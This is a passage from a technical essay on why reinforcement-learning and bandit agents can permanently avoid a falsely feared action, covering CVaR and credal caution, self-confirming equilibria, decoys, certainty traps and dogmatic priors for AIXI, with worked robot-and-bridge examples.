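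Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, can also help make avoidance a stable equilibrium. The credal car has this aversion because it plans for the worst probability that fits the data. With the same 15% rule, a robot that considers only average outcomes would need 37 clean crossings of a new bridge before it preferred the bridge to the corridor, because the upper end of its interval would not fall below 5% until then. If it also used CVaR at 5%, it would need 758, because the upper end would have to fall below 0.25%. Even with no false record to overcome, the robot would keep avoiding the bridge because it lacks data that it will not collect by its own choice.

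A pessimistic bias in an estimator is an error in the estimate, whatever the agent's preferences. The penalties on unfamiliar actions are deliberate biases, while the hot stove effect produces one that nobody designed. Unlike a credal set, a biased estimate doesn't show where the pessimism came from. An interval from 0% to 7.5% for the risk of collapse shows that the robot knows little about the bridge, so a designer can tell that the bridge is worth inspecting. A single estimate of 7.5% could come from many real collapses or from disagreement among critics, and the designer can't tell which from the number alone.

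These forms of caution can be combined or separated. Löhr and colleagues use one setting for the share of bad outcomes that counts and another for the range of probabilities that the agent treats as plausible. An agent can therefore be indifferent to known risk and still guard against unknown odds, or the reverse. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) combines a CVaR objective with optimism about the unknown. Its algorithm guides exploration by shifting probability from the lowest predicted returns to the highest. The agent looks for a policy whose worst outcomes are as good as possible, and it explores on the assumption that unfamiliar actions may provide one.

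One version of Zhang and colleagues' agent scores each plan by the worst half of the outcomes that a group of models predicts. A bad prediction may reflect real danger or only a model's uncertainty, and the score does not distinguish between them. The range of predictions narrows as the agent gathers experience in the new environment, so this caution can fade, but only where the agent goes or where its models generalise correctly.

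### What pessimism buys when the danger is real

The driving task shows the value of pessimism most clearly because it separates risk aversion from the treatment of unknown probabilities. The short route has about a 27% chance of a crash. Löhr and colleagues compared the credal car with one that used the same 10% CVaR objective but treated the measured crash rate as the true rate. After eight visits, a hazard cell still has a 43% chance of having no recorded crashes (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The second car treated such cells as safe and drove into them while data were scarce. The credal car never crashed, whatever the number of visits.

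A larger map, where the direct route crossed twelve hazard cells and had a 13.5% chance of a crash, gave the same result. With 90 observations per hazard cell, the car without a credal set still took the direct route in 73% of runs, and its behavior became safe only at 167 observations per cell. The car with a credal set took the detour from the first observation on.

On the smaller map, this safety lowers the average score by 6.4 points per drive, because the detour scores 14 and the direct route averages 20.4. If the hazard cells were harmless, the direct route would score 32 and the loss would be 18 points. The experiment contains only real hazards, so it measures the protection but not the points lost to a false alarm. The credal car also needs a familiar alternative. It takes the detour because the records contain 1,000 clean visits to each ordinary cell, and with far fewer the detour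 would look dangerous too.

The harm pessimism does to average performance depends partly on how closely it follows the evidence. In a simulated clinic, Löhr and colleagues had programs decide whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The largest penalty was for sending home a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One group of septic patients was nearly absent from the training data. The credal method reduced the average penalty in the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7, while the overall average rose only from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the cautious decision rule to a single estimate, or to credal sets of another type, also improved the worst cases, but these versions sent nearly everyone to intensive care and had roughly three times the average penalty.

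Tao and colleagues also report that their method gave strong protection on nine robot-control tasks. Its average cost was 0.08, where anything below 1 counts as safe, and its reward was 0.72. One competing method earned slightly more reward, 0.76, but had a cost of 8.35.

They then varied how many steps before a violation the agent treats as unsafe. In a running task with a speed limit, a range of one step gave a reward of 1.21 and an unsafe cost of 2.66. A range of 14 steps lowered the cost to 0.07 and the reward to 0.83. At 24 steps, the cost was zero and the reward was 0.41. At 32 steps, both were zero.

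## When a false danger is a stable resting point

Once the robot has moved to the corridor, its route and estimates stay the same each morning. Game theory gives exact conditions under which such a false belief can persist, and recent work on bandits has shown when a greedy agent can end up with one.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, each player responds in the best way to what they believe the others will do, and all these beliefs are correct. *Self-confirming equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) weakens this requirement, so that beliefs have to be correct only about what happens while everyone plays as usual. A player may be wrong about how others would respond to a move that nobody makes, and as long as nobody makes it, no one observes anything that contradicts the mistake.

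The robot has no opponents, only a bridge and a corridor. Battigalli and Lanzani (2024), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, give the definition for a single decision maker in a fixed environment. Let σ stand for a possible model of the environment, σ* for the true model, and μ* for the agent's belief, which spreads weight over the possible models. An action a* and a belief μ* form a self-confirming equilibrium if

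1. a* maximises u(a, μ*) over all actions a
2. μ*({σ : P(m | a*, σ) = P(m | a*, σ*) for every m}) = 1

where u(a, μ*) is the expected reward of action a under the belief, and m is anything the agent might observe. Condition 1 requires the action to be best given the belief. Condition 2 requires every model the agent takes seriously to predict exactly the observations that a* really produces, but leaves those models free to be wrong about every other action. A Nash equilibrium would require a* to be best under the true model.

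Suppose the robot is convinced that one crossing in ten ends in collapse. It expects 5 from the corridor and 0 from the bridge, so the corridor satisfies condition 1. In the corridor it receives 5 whether or not the bridge is sound, so its belief matches every observation, which satisfies condition 2. The robot is therefore in a self-confirming equilibrium. It is not in a Nash equilibrium, because the bridge yields 10 under the true model.

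A belief that misses a danger on the robot's own route fails the same test. If the robot keeps crossing a bridge that collapses one time in ten, and believes the bridge is sound, it will record collapses that it gave zero probability. Any reward lost in a self-confirming equilibrium comes from underestimating a better action. An agent that observes its own rewards must be right about the value of the action it keeps taking, so it can prefer that action to a better one only if it underestimates the better one.

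Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, describe this asymmetry in public policy. A government that wrongly expects a policy to work will try it and learn otherwise, but it may never try a good policy that it believes is harmful. In one of their examples, a policymaker values low unemployment at 2 and low inflation at 1. Unemployment would be low at either inflation level, but the policymaker believes that low inflation would raise unemployment. The policymaker therefore keeps inflation high, which yields 2, because they expect only 1 from low inflation. Low inflation would actually yield 3, but the policymaker never tries it and so never discovers the mistake.

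The policymaker's behaviour is also compatible with a Nash equilibrium, because consumers could in principle respond to low inflation in any way. This reasoning does not apply to false beliefs about nature. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives the example of a person who stays honest because they believe lightning strikes criminals. They never see the belief fail, so it is self-confirming. But lightning does not respond to crime, so the belief cannot be part of a Nash equilibrium. The robot's belief about the bridge is of the same kind.

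### How an agent gets there by learning

Battigalli and Lanzani proved that if a Bayesian learner initially gives the true model some weight, then under mild conditions its beliefs and actions converge to a self-confirming equilibrium with probability 1. The learner's beliefs eventually settle, and repeating the same action forever can then give it no new information.

They illustrate this with a safe action that always gives a reward of 2 and a risky one that gives either 0 or 3. The learner considers two models of the risky action. In the poor model, both rewards are equally likely, for an average of 1.5. In the good model, the reward is 3 five times out of six, for an average of 2.5. In this example, the good model is true, but the learner assigns the poor one a probability of 40% and maximizes only its next expected reward. It expects 2.1 from the risky action, so it tries that action.

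A payoff of 0 is three times as likely under the poor model as under the good one. If the first try pays 0, the weight on the poor model rises from 40% to 67%, the risky action's expected payoff falls to 1.83, and the learner switches to the safe action. The learner also switches after a 3 followed by a 0, which brings the weight to 55%. The chance of at least one 0 in the first two tries is 11/36, so about 31% of such learners abandon the better action by then. They never return, because the safe action pays 2 under both models and so doesn't change the weights.

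A learner's estimate that the danger is real can stay at 67% indefinitely, even though that estimate leaves one chance in three that the learner is avoiding the better action.

### What the agent observes

Whether a false belief can survive depends on the feedback from each action. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, call feedback independent of the agent's own action if the agent learns the same things about the environment whatever it does. A bandit lacks this property by definition, but a robot that received a daily report on traffic over both routes would have such feedback. No false belief about the bridge's value could then satisfy condition 2, so the action the robot believed best would in fact be best.

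Partial feedback removes only some false beliefs. If the robot can see the bridge from the corridor, it cannot keep believing that the bridge has fallen. But it can still believe that one crossing in ten ends in collapse, because it would expect an empty bridge to be standing in that case too. The robot would have to see something cross to refute that belief.

Occasional experiments can even strengthen a false belief. In another example from the 2009 paper by Fudenberg and Levine, two countries attract foreign investors by granting them monopolies. Sometimes one country refuses to grant them, so the investors all go to the other and the first gets nothing. An economist who studies these refusals will conclude that refusing is ruinous. But if both countries refused, the investors would stay, and welfare per country would rise from 3 to 4. An agent that tests one change at a time can likewise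 find each change harmful, even when making several together would help.

### When the agent dislikes unknown odds

An agent in equilibrium knows the odds of its usual action from long experience, but not the odds of the alternatives. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, proved that the set of self-confirming equilibria therefore grows as the agent becomes more averse to ambiguity. They use a criterion that values an action at

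φ⁻¹( average of φ(R) over the models the agent considers )

where R is the action's expected reward under one model. A straight-line φ gives the ordinary average, and the more sharply φ bends downwards, the more the agent dislikes disagreement between models.

Suppose the robot assigns probability p to the bridge being sound, which is worth 10, and the rest to it collapsing one time in ten, which is worth 0. With a straight-line φ, the bridge is worth 10p, and the robot crosses when p is above 50%. With φ(R) = √R, the bridge is worth 10p², and the robot crosses only when p is above about 71%. With extreme ambiguity aversion, only the worst model counts, and the robot stays in the corridor as long as it has any doubt. An ambiguity-neutral robot that is 60% sure the bridge is sound would cross and soon learn the truth. A robot with the same belief but the square-root φ would stay in the corridor,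 in equilibrium, although it thinks the bridge is probably safe.

Ambiguity aversion also makes an agent experiment less on the way to equilibrium, because the agent dislikes actions with unknown odds, and those are the ones it could learn from. Battigalli and colleagues concluded in 2019 that such an agent is more likely to get stuck in what they call a "certainty trap".

### Decoys

A self-confirming equilibrium may exist without any agent reaching it. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) found the exact condition under which a greedy agent can reach one. Such failures are typical when the arms are unrelated, as Banihashem and colleagues note. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) works this out for arms that fail their first trial. In a structured bandit, the agent knows something about how the arms' rewards relate, so trying one arm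 can give it information about another.

The agent has a finite set F of reward functions, each of which assigns an average reward to every arm. One of them, f*, is the true function, but the agent does not know which. After some warm-up data, the agent repeatedly finds the function in F with the smallest total squared error on all rewards so far and takes that function's best arm.

A suboptimal arm is self-identifiable if knowing its exact average reward is enough to prove that it is suboptimal. That is, every function in F that agrees with f* on this arm assigns a higher average reward to some other arm. The problem is self-identifiable if every suboptimal arm has this property.

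A decoy is a false function f_dec in F whose best arm, a_dec, satisfies

f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*)

where a* is the truly best arm. An agent that believes the decoy takes an inferior arm and receives, on average, exactly the reward it expects. A problem is self-identifiable if and only if it has no decoy.

The belief that the bridge collapses one time in ten is a decoy, and the corridor is its decoy arm:

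| Reward function | Corridor | Bridge | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound bridge (true, f*) | 5 | 10 | Bridge |
| Collapse on one crossing in ten (f_dec) | 5 | 0 | Corridor |

Both functions give the corridor 5, which is less than the 10 available on the bridge.

### The theorem

Slivkins and colleagues measure failure by regret, the total reward an agent has lost by round t compared with always taking the best arm. They scale average rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the problem has no decoy, a greedy agent's expected regret satisfies

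E[R(t)] ≤ T₀ + (K / Γ(f*))² × O(log t)

where T₀ is the number of warm-up rounds and K the number of arms. The gap Γ(f*) is the smallest non-zero difference, on any arm, between f* and another function in F. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, the average loss per round falls to zero.

If the problem has a decoy, and the warm-up consists of one trial of each arm, then there is a positive probability p_dec that the agent takes the decoy arm in every later round, forever. It satisfies

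p_dec ≥ e^(−O(K / Γ(f_dec)²))

Expected regret is then at least p_dec × (f*(a*) − f*(a_dec)) × (t − T₀), which grows in proportion to time.

The proof of the second part combines two events.

1. In the warm-up, every arm except the decoy arm happens to give a reward within Γ(f_dec)/2 of what the decoy predicts. For the robot, this means a crossing that goes badly enough to look like evidence of a dangerous bridge.
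2. In all later rounds, the running average of the decoy arm stays within Γ(f_dec)/2 of its true value. The corridor keeps paying about what it should.

Together, these events make the decoy fit the data on each arm at least as well as any other function in F, and strictly better on at least one. The agent therefore takes the decoy arm, which adds no data about the other arms, so the same comparison holds in the next round. The events concern different arms and are independent, so the probability that both occur is the product of their probabilities. Both probabilities are positive, even with the requirement on all later rounds, because an average varies less as it accumulates data.

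If the two functions in the table are the only candidates, the robot's risk of adopting the decoy can be calculated exactly. The theorem's noise has a standard deviation of 10 on the robot's scale of 0 to 10. The functions agree on the corridor, so only the warm-up crossings help the robot choose between them. It adopts the decoy if those crossings average below 5. The probability of this is 31% after one crossing, about 6% after ten, and less than one in a million after a hundred.

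The general guarantee is far weaker. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the lower bound on p_dec is e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The true probability may be much larger, but the theorem establishes only in which problems permanent failure is possible, not how often it occurs.

The robot's false collapse came from a broken sensor, which falls outside the theorem's assumptions about noise. But the fault has the same effect as the first event, and the rest of the argument applies unchanged.

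An agent can fall into this trap even when the problem is easy. Crossing the bridge is both the best action and the test that would confirm the bridge is sound, so an agent that knew where to look would lose almost no reward by getting the information. Slivkins and colleagues give a two-armed example with the same structure, in which the greedy agent fails even though pulling the optimal arm would confirm that it is optimal. The agent succeeds in the reverse case, where confirming the truth requires trying an inferior arm.

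### From single choices to whole episodes

A reinforcement learning agent usually makes many decisions in a row and observes more than a final reward. The same paper extends the result to episodic reinforcement learning by treating each complete policy as an arm. A model M assigns to each policy a probability distribution over the reward and everything the agent observes during the episode. The greedy agent picks the model that makes its history most likely and follows the policy that is best under that model.

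A decoy is now a model M_dec whose best policy π_dec satisfies two requirements:

M_dec(π_dec) and M*(π_dec) are the same distribution, and f*(π_dec) < f*(π*)

where M* is the true model, π* is its best policy, and f* gives true expected reward. Equal average rewards no longer suffice, because every observation along the way has to match too. Again, the agent succeeds with any warm-up data if no decoy exists, and has a positive chance of permanent failure with some warm-up data if one does.

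Phantom dangers can easily fit this definition. An altered version of the true environment might differ only in that entering one state is catastrophic. A policy that never reaches that state produces identical episodes in both versions. If this policy is best in the altered version but not in the true one, the altered version is a decoy, provided the agent considers it as a possible model. A phantom danger that lies off the best route is not a decoy, since avoiding it does not reduce the agent's return.

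The extension assumes that no observation is more than B times as likely under one model as under another, for some finite B. This assumption fails if a recorded collapse is impossible under one model but possible under another. If the true model includes a false alarm once in a thousand crossings, a recorded collapse is 100 times as likely under the one-in-ten model, and the assumption holds with B = 100. The lower bound on the failure probability shrinks rapidly as B, the number of policies or the amount of warm-up data increases, so it can be even smaller than in the bandit case.

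### Where structure helps

Knowing how the rewards of different arms are related rarely protects a greedy agent in the standard structured bandits. Slivkins and colleagues showed that decoys exist for almost all problems in which rewards are a linear function of an arm's features, a polynomial function of its position, or merely similar for similar arms.

A small linear example shows why. Suppose a machine has two switches, each set to +1 or −1, and its average reward is 0.5 times the first setting plus 0.3 times the second. The best choice is to set both to +1, for a reward of 0.8. Setting only the second to −1 gives 0.2. An agent that falsely believes the weights are 0.1 and −0.1 will think this worse setting is the best one and expect a reward of 0.2. The actual average is also 0.2, so the agent has no reason to change the second switch.

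Variety in the agent's circumstances can help more. In a linear contextual bandit, each arm's features change from round to round, while one set of unknown weights converts the features of every arm into rewards. If each arm's features vary enough, and independently of the other arms', there are no decoys, because any policy generates enough data to determine all the weights. For example, if slope, wetness and load affected the corridor and the bridge through the same weights, corridor trips under varied conditions would reveal the bridge's value. But if the bridge has a feature that the corridor never has, such as a span over water, no corridor trip can reveal that feature's weight, and a decoy can exist. Decoys are also common when the agent knows only that similar situations give similar rewards.

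The robot can escape the false danger completely if it knows that the average rewards of the two routes sum to 15. Any route that averages less than 7.5 must then be the worse one, so the robot can tell that a route is suboptimal from that route's average reward alone. The decoy in the table is impossible under this constraint because its values sum to 5.

Suppose the robot's log again starts with nine good crossings and one false collapse. Each corridor trip that pays 5 now counts as evidence that the bridge is worth 10. The least-squares estimates after n trips, by either route, are

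corridor = 5 + 100/n, bridge = 10 − 100/n

At n = 10 the estimates are 15 and 0, so the robot takes the corridor. Both estimates reach 7.5 at n = 40, and after one more trip the robot returns to the bridge. It recovers after 31 corridor trips, without any exploratory crossings.

The rescue works only if the assumed structure is true. If the robot wrongly believes that the rewards sum to 8, its trips through the corridor push its estimate for the bridge to 3, and it avoids the bridge for good. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the true function to be in F. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) found in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* that when a learner's models exclude the truth, its behaviour can settle only in a form of Berk–Nash equilibrium, where it acts optimally under the models that best fit its observations.

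### CVaR agents and changing environments

Slivkins and colleagues proved their theorems for agents that maximise average reward. Applying them to a CVaR agent is an inference from the definition of equilibrium, and their paper does not prove it. Condition 2 only requires beliefs to match observations, so it is the same for every objective. Condition 1 changes because the action must now have the best CVaR under the agent's belief.

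More false beliefs then meet both conditions, because at α = 0.05 the believed collapse rate only has to exceed 0.25%, instead of 5%, to keep the robot in the corridor. The failure half of the proof for episodes uses the objective only to select the best policy for the most likely model, so it seems to apply also to an agent that fits models this way and then maximises CVaR. It does not cover agents that fit no model, such as those trained with the policy-gradient methods.

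All these results also assume that the environment doesn't change. If the corridor floods and its reward falls to −1, the greedy robot with an estimate of 0 for the bridge will cross it, and the equilibrium ends. But a short flood may not correct the false belief. The robot needs 11 good crossings to recover, so it returns to the corridor if the flood ends within ten days and the old reward comes back.

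A change in the bridge itself has no such effect, because the robot in the corridor doesn't observe it. Fudenberg and Levine noted in 2009 that periodic shifts in the environment make it worthwhile to keep experimenting even after long experience, so a robot that expects change has a reason to test a bridge it currently believes is dangerous.

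## Whether an agent that values information will test the danger

A greedy robot compares only the rewards it expects on the next trip, so it ignores what it could learn by crossing a bridge it expects to be dangerous. A robot with foresight also counts the rewards from later trips, when it could use what it learned. It therefore has a good reason to test the bridge, since one crossing could improve years of trips. Whether it does depends on its objective and on exactly what danger it expects.

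### When one crossing is worth the risk

Suppose 100 trips remain and a dangerous bridge would collapse on the first crossing, so one crossing shows whether the danger is real. If the bridge is sound, the robot gains 5 on each remaining trip, or 500 in total. If it collapses, the robot receives −90 instead of 5, a loss of 95, and returns to the corridor. Let q be the probability the robot assigns to the danger being real.

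A risk-neutral robot tests the bridge if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

500(1 − q) > 95q, or q < 500/595 ≈ 0.84

It will therefore cross even if it thinks the bridge is probably deadly.

Now suppose the robot maximises the CVaR at 5% of its total reward over the 100 trips. If q is below 0.05, the worst 5% of outcomes contain all the collapses and, for the remaining share of 0.05 − q, successful crossings. Compared with staying in the corridor, the CVaR of a test is

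[−95q + 500(0.05 − q)] / 0.05

This is positive only if q < 0.05 × 500/595 ≈ 0.042. If q is 0.05 or more, collapses fill the whole of the worst 5%, and the CVaR is −95 whatever a sound bridge would pay. A gain of a million would not persuade this robot to cross. (Neither threshold comes from a published study. Both are calculations from the numbers of the example.)

With n trips left, the risk-neutral threshold is n/(n + 19), and the CVaR threshold is 5% of that. The risk-neutral threshold is 5% for a single trip, the same as the greedy robot's, and rises to 84% for 100 trips and 98% for 1,000. The CVaR threshold rises from 0.25% for a single trip to 4.2% for 100, but stays below 5% however many trips are left.

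The result changes little if one crossing is not enough to show whether the danger is real. A robot that suspects a collapse on one crossing in ten can plan to keep crossing until the first collapse. If the danger is real, this plan loses an average of 50 compared with using the corridor, because the robot makes about ten crossings, each worth 5 less than a corridor trip. The thresholds become 0.91 and 0.045.

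It matters much more whether the feared loss is permanent:

| What the robot fears | Loss over 100 trips | Risk-neutral threshold | CVaR threshold at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One collapse, then a return to the corridor | 95 | 84% | 4.2% |
| A collapse that destroys the robot | 590 | 46% | 2.3% |
| A reward of −90 on every remaining trip | 9,500 | 5% | 0.25% |

With a longer horizon, the risk-neutral threshold approaches 100% in the first row, where the feared outcome is a single accident. In the second row it never exceeds 50%, because a destroyed robot also loses all its future corridor trips. In the third row, where the feared punishment never ends, it stays at 5%, because the possible gain and the possible loss grow together.

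The robot's q also depends on how far it trusts its log. If it considers its sensor infallible, the recorded collapse makes q equal to 1, and the robot never tests. It might instead know that the sensor falsely reports a collapse once in a thousand crossings, and initially give the bridge a 1% chance of being the kind that collapses one time in ten. Nine good crossings and one recorded collapse then bring q to about 28%. The risk-neutral robot crosses again, while the CVaR robot stays in the corridor. The CVaR robot would cross only if it had initially put that chance below about 0.12%. If the robot initially thought both kinds of bridge equally likely, q would be about 97.5%, and even the risk-neutral robot would stay away.

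### Fears that lie two steps away

Patience also determines which false beliefs can survive in a population of learners. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, argue that patient, rational learners reject a false belief about what follows one departure from their usual behaviour, but can keep one about something two or more departures away.

The example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, a collection of Babylonian laws. Under its second law, a person accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law seems to be based on the belief that the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why anyone would need such an elaborate procedure when it would be simpler to teach people that lightning strikes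 criminals.

They answer that people would discover the lightning threat is false. Suppose young people grow up thinking it very likely, but not certain, that lightning punishes criminals. Those who are patient commit a few crimes to see what happens, because the knowledge could be useful for a lifetime. They learn that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and people stop believing the story.

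With the river, young people who experiment with crime face truthful accusers and a real risk of drowning, so they correctly learn that crime isn't worth it. The false belief is about the next step, where an accuser decides whether to name the guilty person or an innocent one. Suppose that half of those thrown in drown, that death counts as −10, and that a successful lie is worth 2 to the accuser. Telling the truth gives the accuser −5 on average, because the guilty person survives half the time and the accuser then dies. The accuser thinks an innocent person would certainly survive, and so expects 2 − 10 = −8 from lying. But the innocent drown as often as the guilty, so lying would actually give −3 on average.

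A single false accusation could expose the error, but an accuser gets a turn only after a crime, and crimes are rare. The accuser might wait a long time to use what they learned, so even a patient one may not think it worth the risk. More patience does not solve this, because as lives get longer, people spend a smaller share of them experimenting with crime, and accusers get turns less often.

*Superstition and Rational Learning* proves the survival result under fairly strict conditions:

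- Every player sees all earlier moves and moves at most once in each play of the game.
- No player has two different actions that could lead to the same payoff for that player.
- Nobody randomises, except nature, and nature does so only off the usual path.
- Players start with beliefs that rule nothing out.
- Lives become very long first, and only then does patience become nearly perfect.

The theorem shows that such a superstition can last for some initial beliefs, but it doesn't establish how often this would happen. In the Hammurabi game, a society in which everyone commits crimes and accusers lie is also stable.

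The robot's fear of the bridge resembles the lightning story because crossing the bridge is a single departure from the usual route, and the bridge's condition doesn't depend on anyone else's choice. Learners who maximise average reward, keep some doubt and are patient enough should therefore discover that the bridge is sound. Some learners with limited patience will still give up after bad luck, as Denrell's optimal learners did. The theorem doesn't cover the CVaR robot, whose ceiling of 5% holds however patient it is.

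Suppose the feared danger is two steps away, past a second fork beyond the bridge. One branch follows a quay and makes the whole trip worth 3. The other goes through a safe tunnel and makes the trip worth 10. A dispatching program chooses between the corridor and the bridge, and a separate guidance program chooses at the second fork. The guidance program wrongly rates the tunnel as likely to cave in, so it avoids it. Crossing the bridge is therefore worth only 3, and the dispatcher is right to prefer the corridor. The dispatcher has no error to correct, and its choice keeps the guidance program from reaching the second fork.

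The guidance program would lose 93 in a cave-in and gain 7 on each later visit if the tunnel is sound. If it discounts rewards by 1% per trip and gets a turn on every trip, it tests the tunnel when it estimates the chance of a cave-in at below 88%. If it gets a turn only once in 100 trips, the threshold drops to 11%. When its estimate is above the threshold, it keeps avoiding the tunnel, and each trip yields 5 instead of 10.

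*Superstition and Rational Learning* describes a similar loss in a game where three players move in turn, each choosing to stop or pass. If all pass, each receives 2. The second player would stop, mistakenly believing that the third would stop too. The first player foresees this and stops at once, so the payoffs are 1, 0 and 0. The third player never gets to move, so the others never learn that the third would have passed.

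A single robot that plans the whole route would avoid this problem, because it could treat "bridge, then tunnel" as one alternative to the corridor. The gain and loss would be the same as in the original example, so its threshold would again be 84%. The problem arises when different agents, or separately trained parts of one agent, control the two steps. It also affects random exploration. With ε = 0.1, an agent that makes each choice separately reaches the tunnel on about one trip in 400.

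### When the agent dislikes unknown odds

The thresholds above treat q as an ordinary probability. Ambiguity aversion makes a test even less attractive, and an example in the 2015 paper by Battigalli and colleagues shows how an agent can then settle for a lower reward than it could get.

A player can take a sure payoff slightly above 1 or enter one of two guessing games. In each game, the player and an opponent from a large population choose heads or tails. The low-stakes game pays the player 2 if the choices match and 1 if they differ. The high-stakes game pays 4 or 0. If half the opponents choose heads, the low-stakes game pays 1.5 on average and the high-stakes game pays 2.

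Suppose a player has played the low-stakes game for years and knows that it is worth 1.5. If the player is ambiguity-neutral and thinks that a share μ of the high-stakes opponents choose heads, they expect 4μ from playing heads and 4(1 − μ) from playing tails. At least one of these is 2 or more for any μ, so the player always has a reason to leave the low-stakes game for the high-stakes one.

An ambiguity-averse player can settle there. Suppose the player thinks that either all high-stakes opponents choose heads or all choose tails, with equal probability. Under the square-root criterion used earlier for the bridge, either choice in that game is then worth

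(½√4 + ½√0)² = 1

The player stays with the known payoff of 1.5 and gives up an average of 0.5 per round. A player who considers only the worst possibility can get stuck at the sure payoff. This player has tried neither game and values them at 1 and 0, although both would pay more on average.

The theorem that greater ambiguity aversion enlarges the set of equilibria requires that agents observe their own payoffs. The extra equilibria disappear if the agent learns the same things whatever it does. They also disappear if it can commit to a coin toss, because choosing heads or tails at random in the high-stakes game guarantees an average payoff of 2 against any opponents.

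A coin toss would not help the robot, because the condition of the bridge still matters under any random mixture of the two routes. Ambiguity aversion also does not give the robot any new equilibrium route. An ambiguity-neutral robot can already be stuck in the corridor if it is sure enough of the danger, and an ambiguity-averse robot can be stuck there with a weaker suspicion. This leaves the question of how often a learner gets stuck.

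### Certainty traps

Battigalli and colleagues studied that question in 2019. Their main example is an urn of black, yellow and green balls. The agent knows that a third of the balls are black, and it thinks the share of yellow balls is equally likely to be two thirds, one third or zero. In each round it bets on black or yellow, wins 1 if it is right, and learns only whether it has won.

Both bets have an expected payoff of 1/3 in the first round, but the agent learns only from the yellow one. A win raises the expected payoff of yellow to 5/9, and a loss lowers it to 2/9, after which the agent can return to black. An ambiguity-neutral agent that cares at all about the future can therefore gain useful information by betting on yellow first, without giving up any expected payoff in that round.

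An ambiguity-averse agent can get the same information only by making a bet it dislikes. Battigalli and colleagues use the criterion φ(R) = −e^(−λR), where a larger λ means stronger aversion, and consider an impatient agent that values each round at 0.39 times the one before. At λ = 1, the agent gives up the equivalent of 0.037 now by betting on yellow and expects to gain 0.044 later, so it tries the bet. At λ = 2, it would give up 0.071 and expect to gain only 0.041, so it bets on black forever.

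If two thirds of the balls are actually yellow, the first agent wins its test with probability 2/3 and keeps choosing yellow. If it loses, it returns to black permanently. Raising λ from 1 to 2 therefore raises the chance of a permanent mistake from 1/3 to 1.

This is a certainty trap, and Battigalli and colleagues prove that the pattern extends beyond the urn. If an ambiguity-neutral agent would choose an action whose odds it knows, an ambiguity-averse agent with the same beliefs will too. When only one action has unknown odds, the averse agent also settles no later than the neutral one. If the averse agent ends up with the truly best action, so does the neutral agent, but the neutral agent may end up with it when the averse agent does not.

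These results assume that the agent correctly predicts its own later choices and has no reason to depart from its plan at any single step. They also assume that its beliefs come to include at least one model that predicts its observations as well as the true model does. The robot's choice at the fork meets the condition on actions because the corridor is known and only the bridge is uncertain.

According to Battigalli and colleagues, an agent that dislikes uncertainty would typically pay more for a direct answer than one that doesn't. But in their model the agent can't buy the answer and can get it only by taking the action it dislikes. They cite experiments by Anderson, published in 2012, in which people experimented less than ordinary expected-reward theory would predict from what they would pay for the information.

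The result can reverse when several actions have unknown odds. In another of their examples, the market is equally likely to be good or bad. An aggressive bet pays 10 with probability 0.9 in a good market and 0.1 in a bad one, and otherwise pays nothing. A conservative bet pays 5 in a good market and 4 in a bad one, so its payoff reveals which market it is. Not betting pays 4.2.

An ambiguity-neutral agent that looks only at the next payoff bets aggressively, because the aggressive bet pays 5 on average and the conservative bet 4.5. Even if the market is good, the aggressive bet has a 10% chance of paying nothing. If that happens, the agent thinks the market is probably bad, stops betting and never learns otherwise. A moderately ambiguity-averse agent starts with the conservative bet, discovers that the market is good and bets aggressively from then on.

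Battigalli and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in applications, but the possibility seems less remote for a robot. If it could drive onto the first metre of the bridge and measure how far the surface sags, the cautious action would also be the informative one.

### The dogmatic prior

A prior can also make every departure from a policy look ruinous. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied this case with AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives some initial probability to every environment that a computer program could describe. It updates them by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but no agent with the same beliefs could value information more accurately.

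Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Leike and Hutter scale total discounted reward to the same range. The construction has three steps:

1. Pick any computable policy, such as always taking the corridor, and a small number ε.
2. Define an environment that produces exactly the observations the agent's ordinary prior predicts, as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell".
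3. Give this environment a relative weight of 1/(1 + ε), and the ordinary prior the remaining ε/(1 + ε).

Under the new prior, a deviation is worth at most

[1/(1 + ε)] × 0 + [ε/(1 + ε)] × 1 < ε

The agent therefore follows the policy whenever it expects the policy to yield more than ε. With ε = 0.01, the weight on hell is about 99%. Experience never reduces this weight, because both parts of the prior make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy. The agent can therefore learn to predict the results of its own behaviour perfectly while remaining wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

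A later version, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives each environment a much more probable twin. The twin is identical except that it sends an agent that deviates from the protected policy to hell. If another policy would do better in the true environment, that environment's twin is a decoy.

The agent does abandon the policy if its prospects under that policy become poor enough, because it then has little to lose. Hell also cannot deter an agent that looks only one step ahead in a prediction task. Another exception is environments where every state remains reachable, so no mistake is permanent. In these environments, an agent that looks further and further ahead as it ages approaches optimal behaviour.

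One objection is that such priors are contrived. The prior depends on the choice of programming language, because environments with shorter programs get more weight, and Leike and Hutter say that the languages behind these priors should count as unnatural. In the LessWrong discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, one participant objected that hell has a high probability only because someone set it "artificially". Another suspected that the problem would arise only in a language designed to cause it, though nobody offered a proof.

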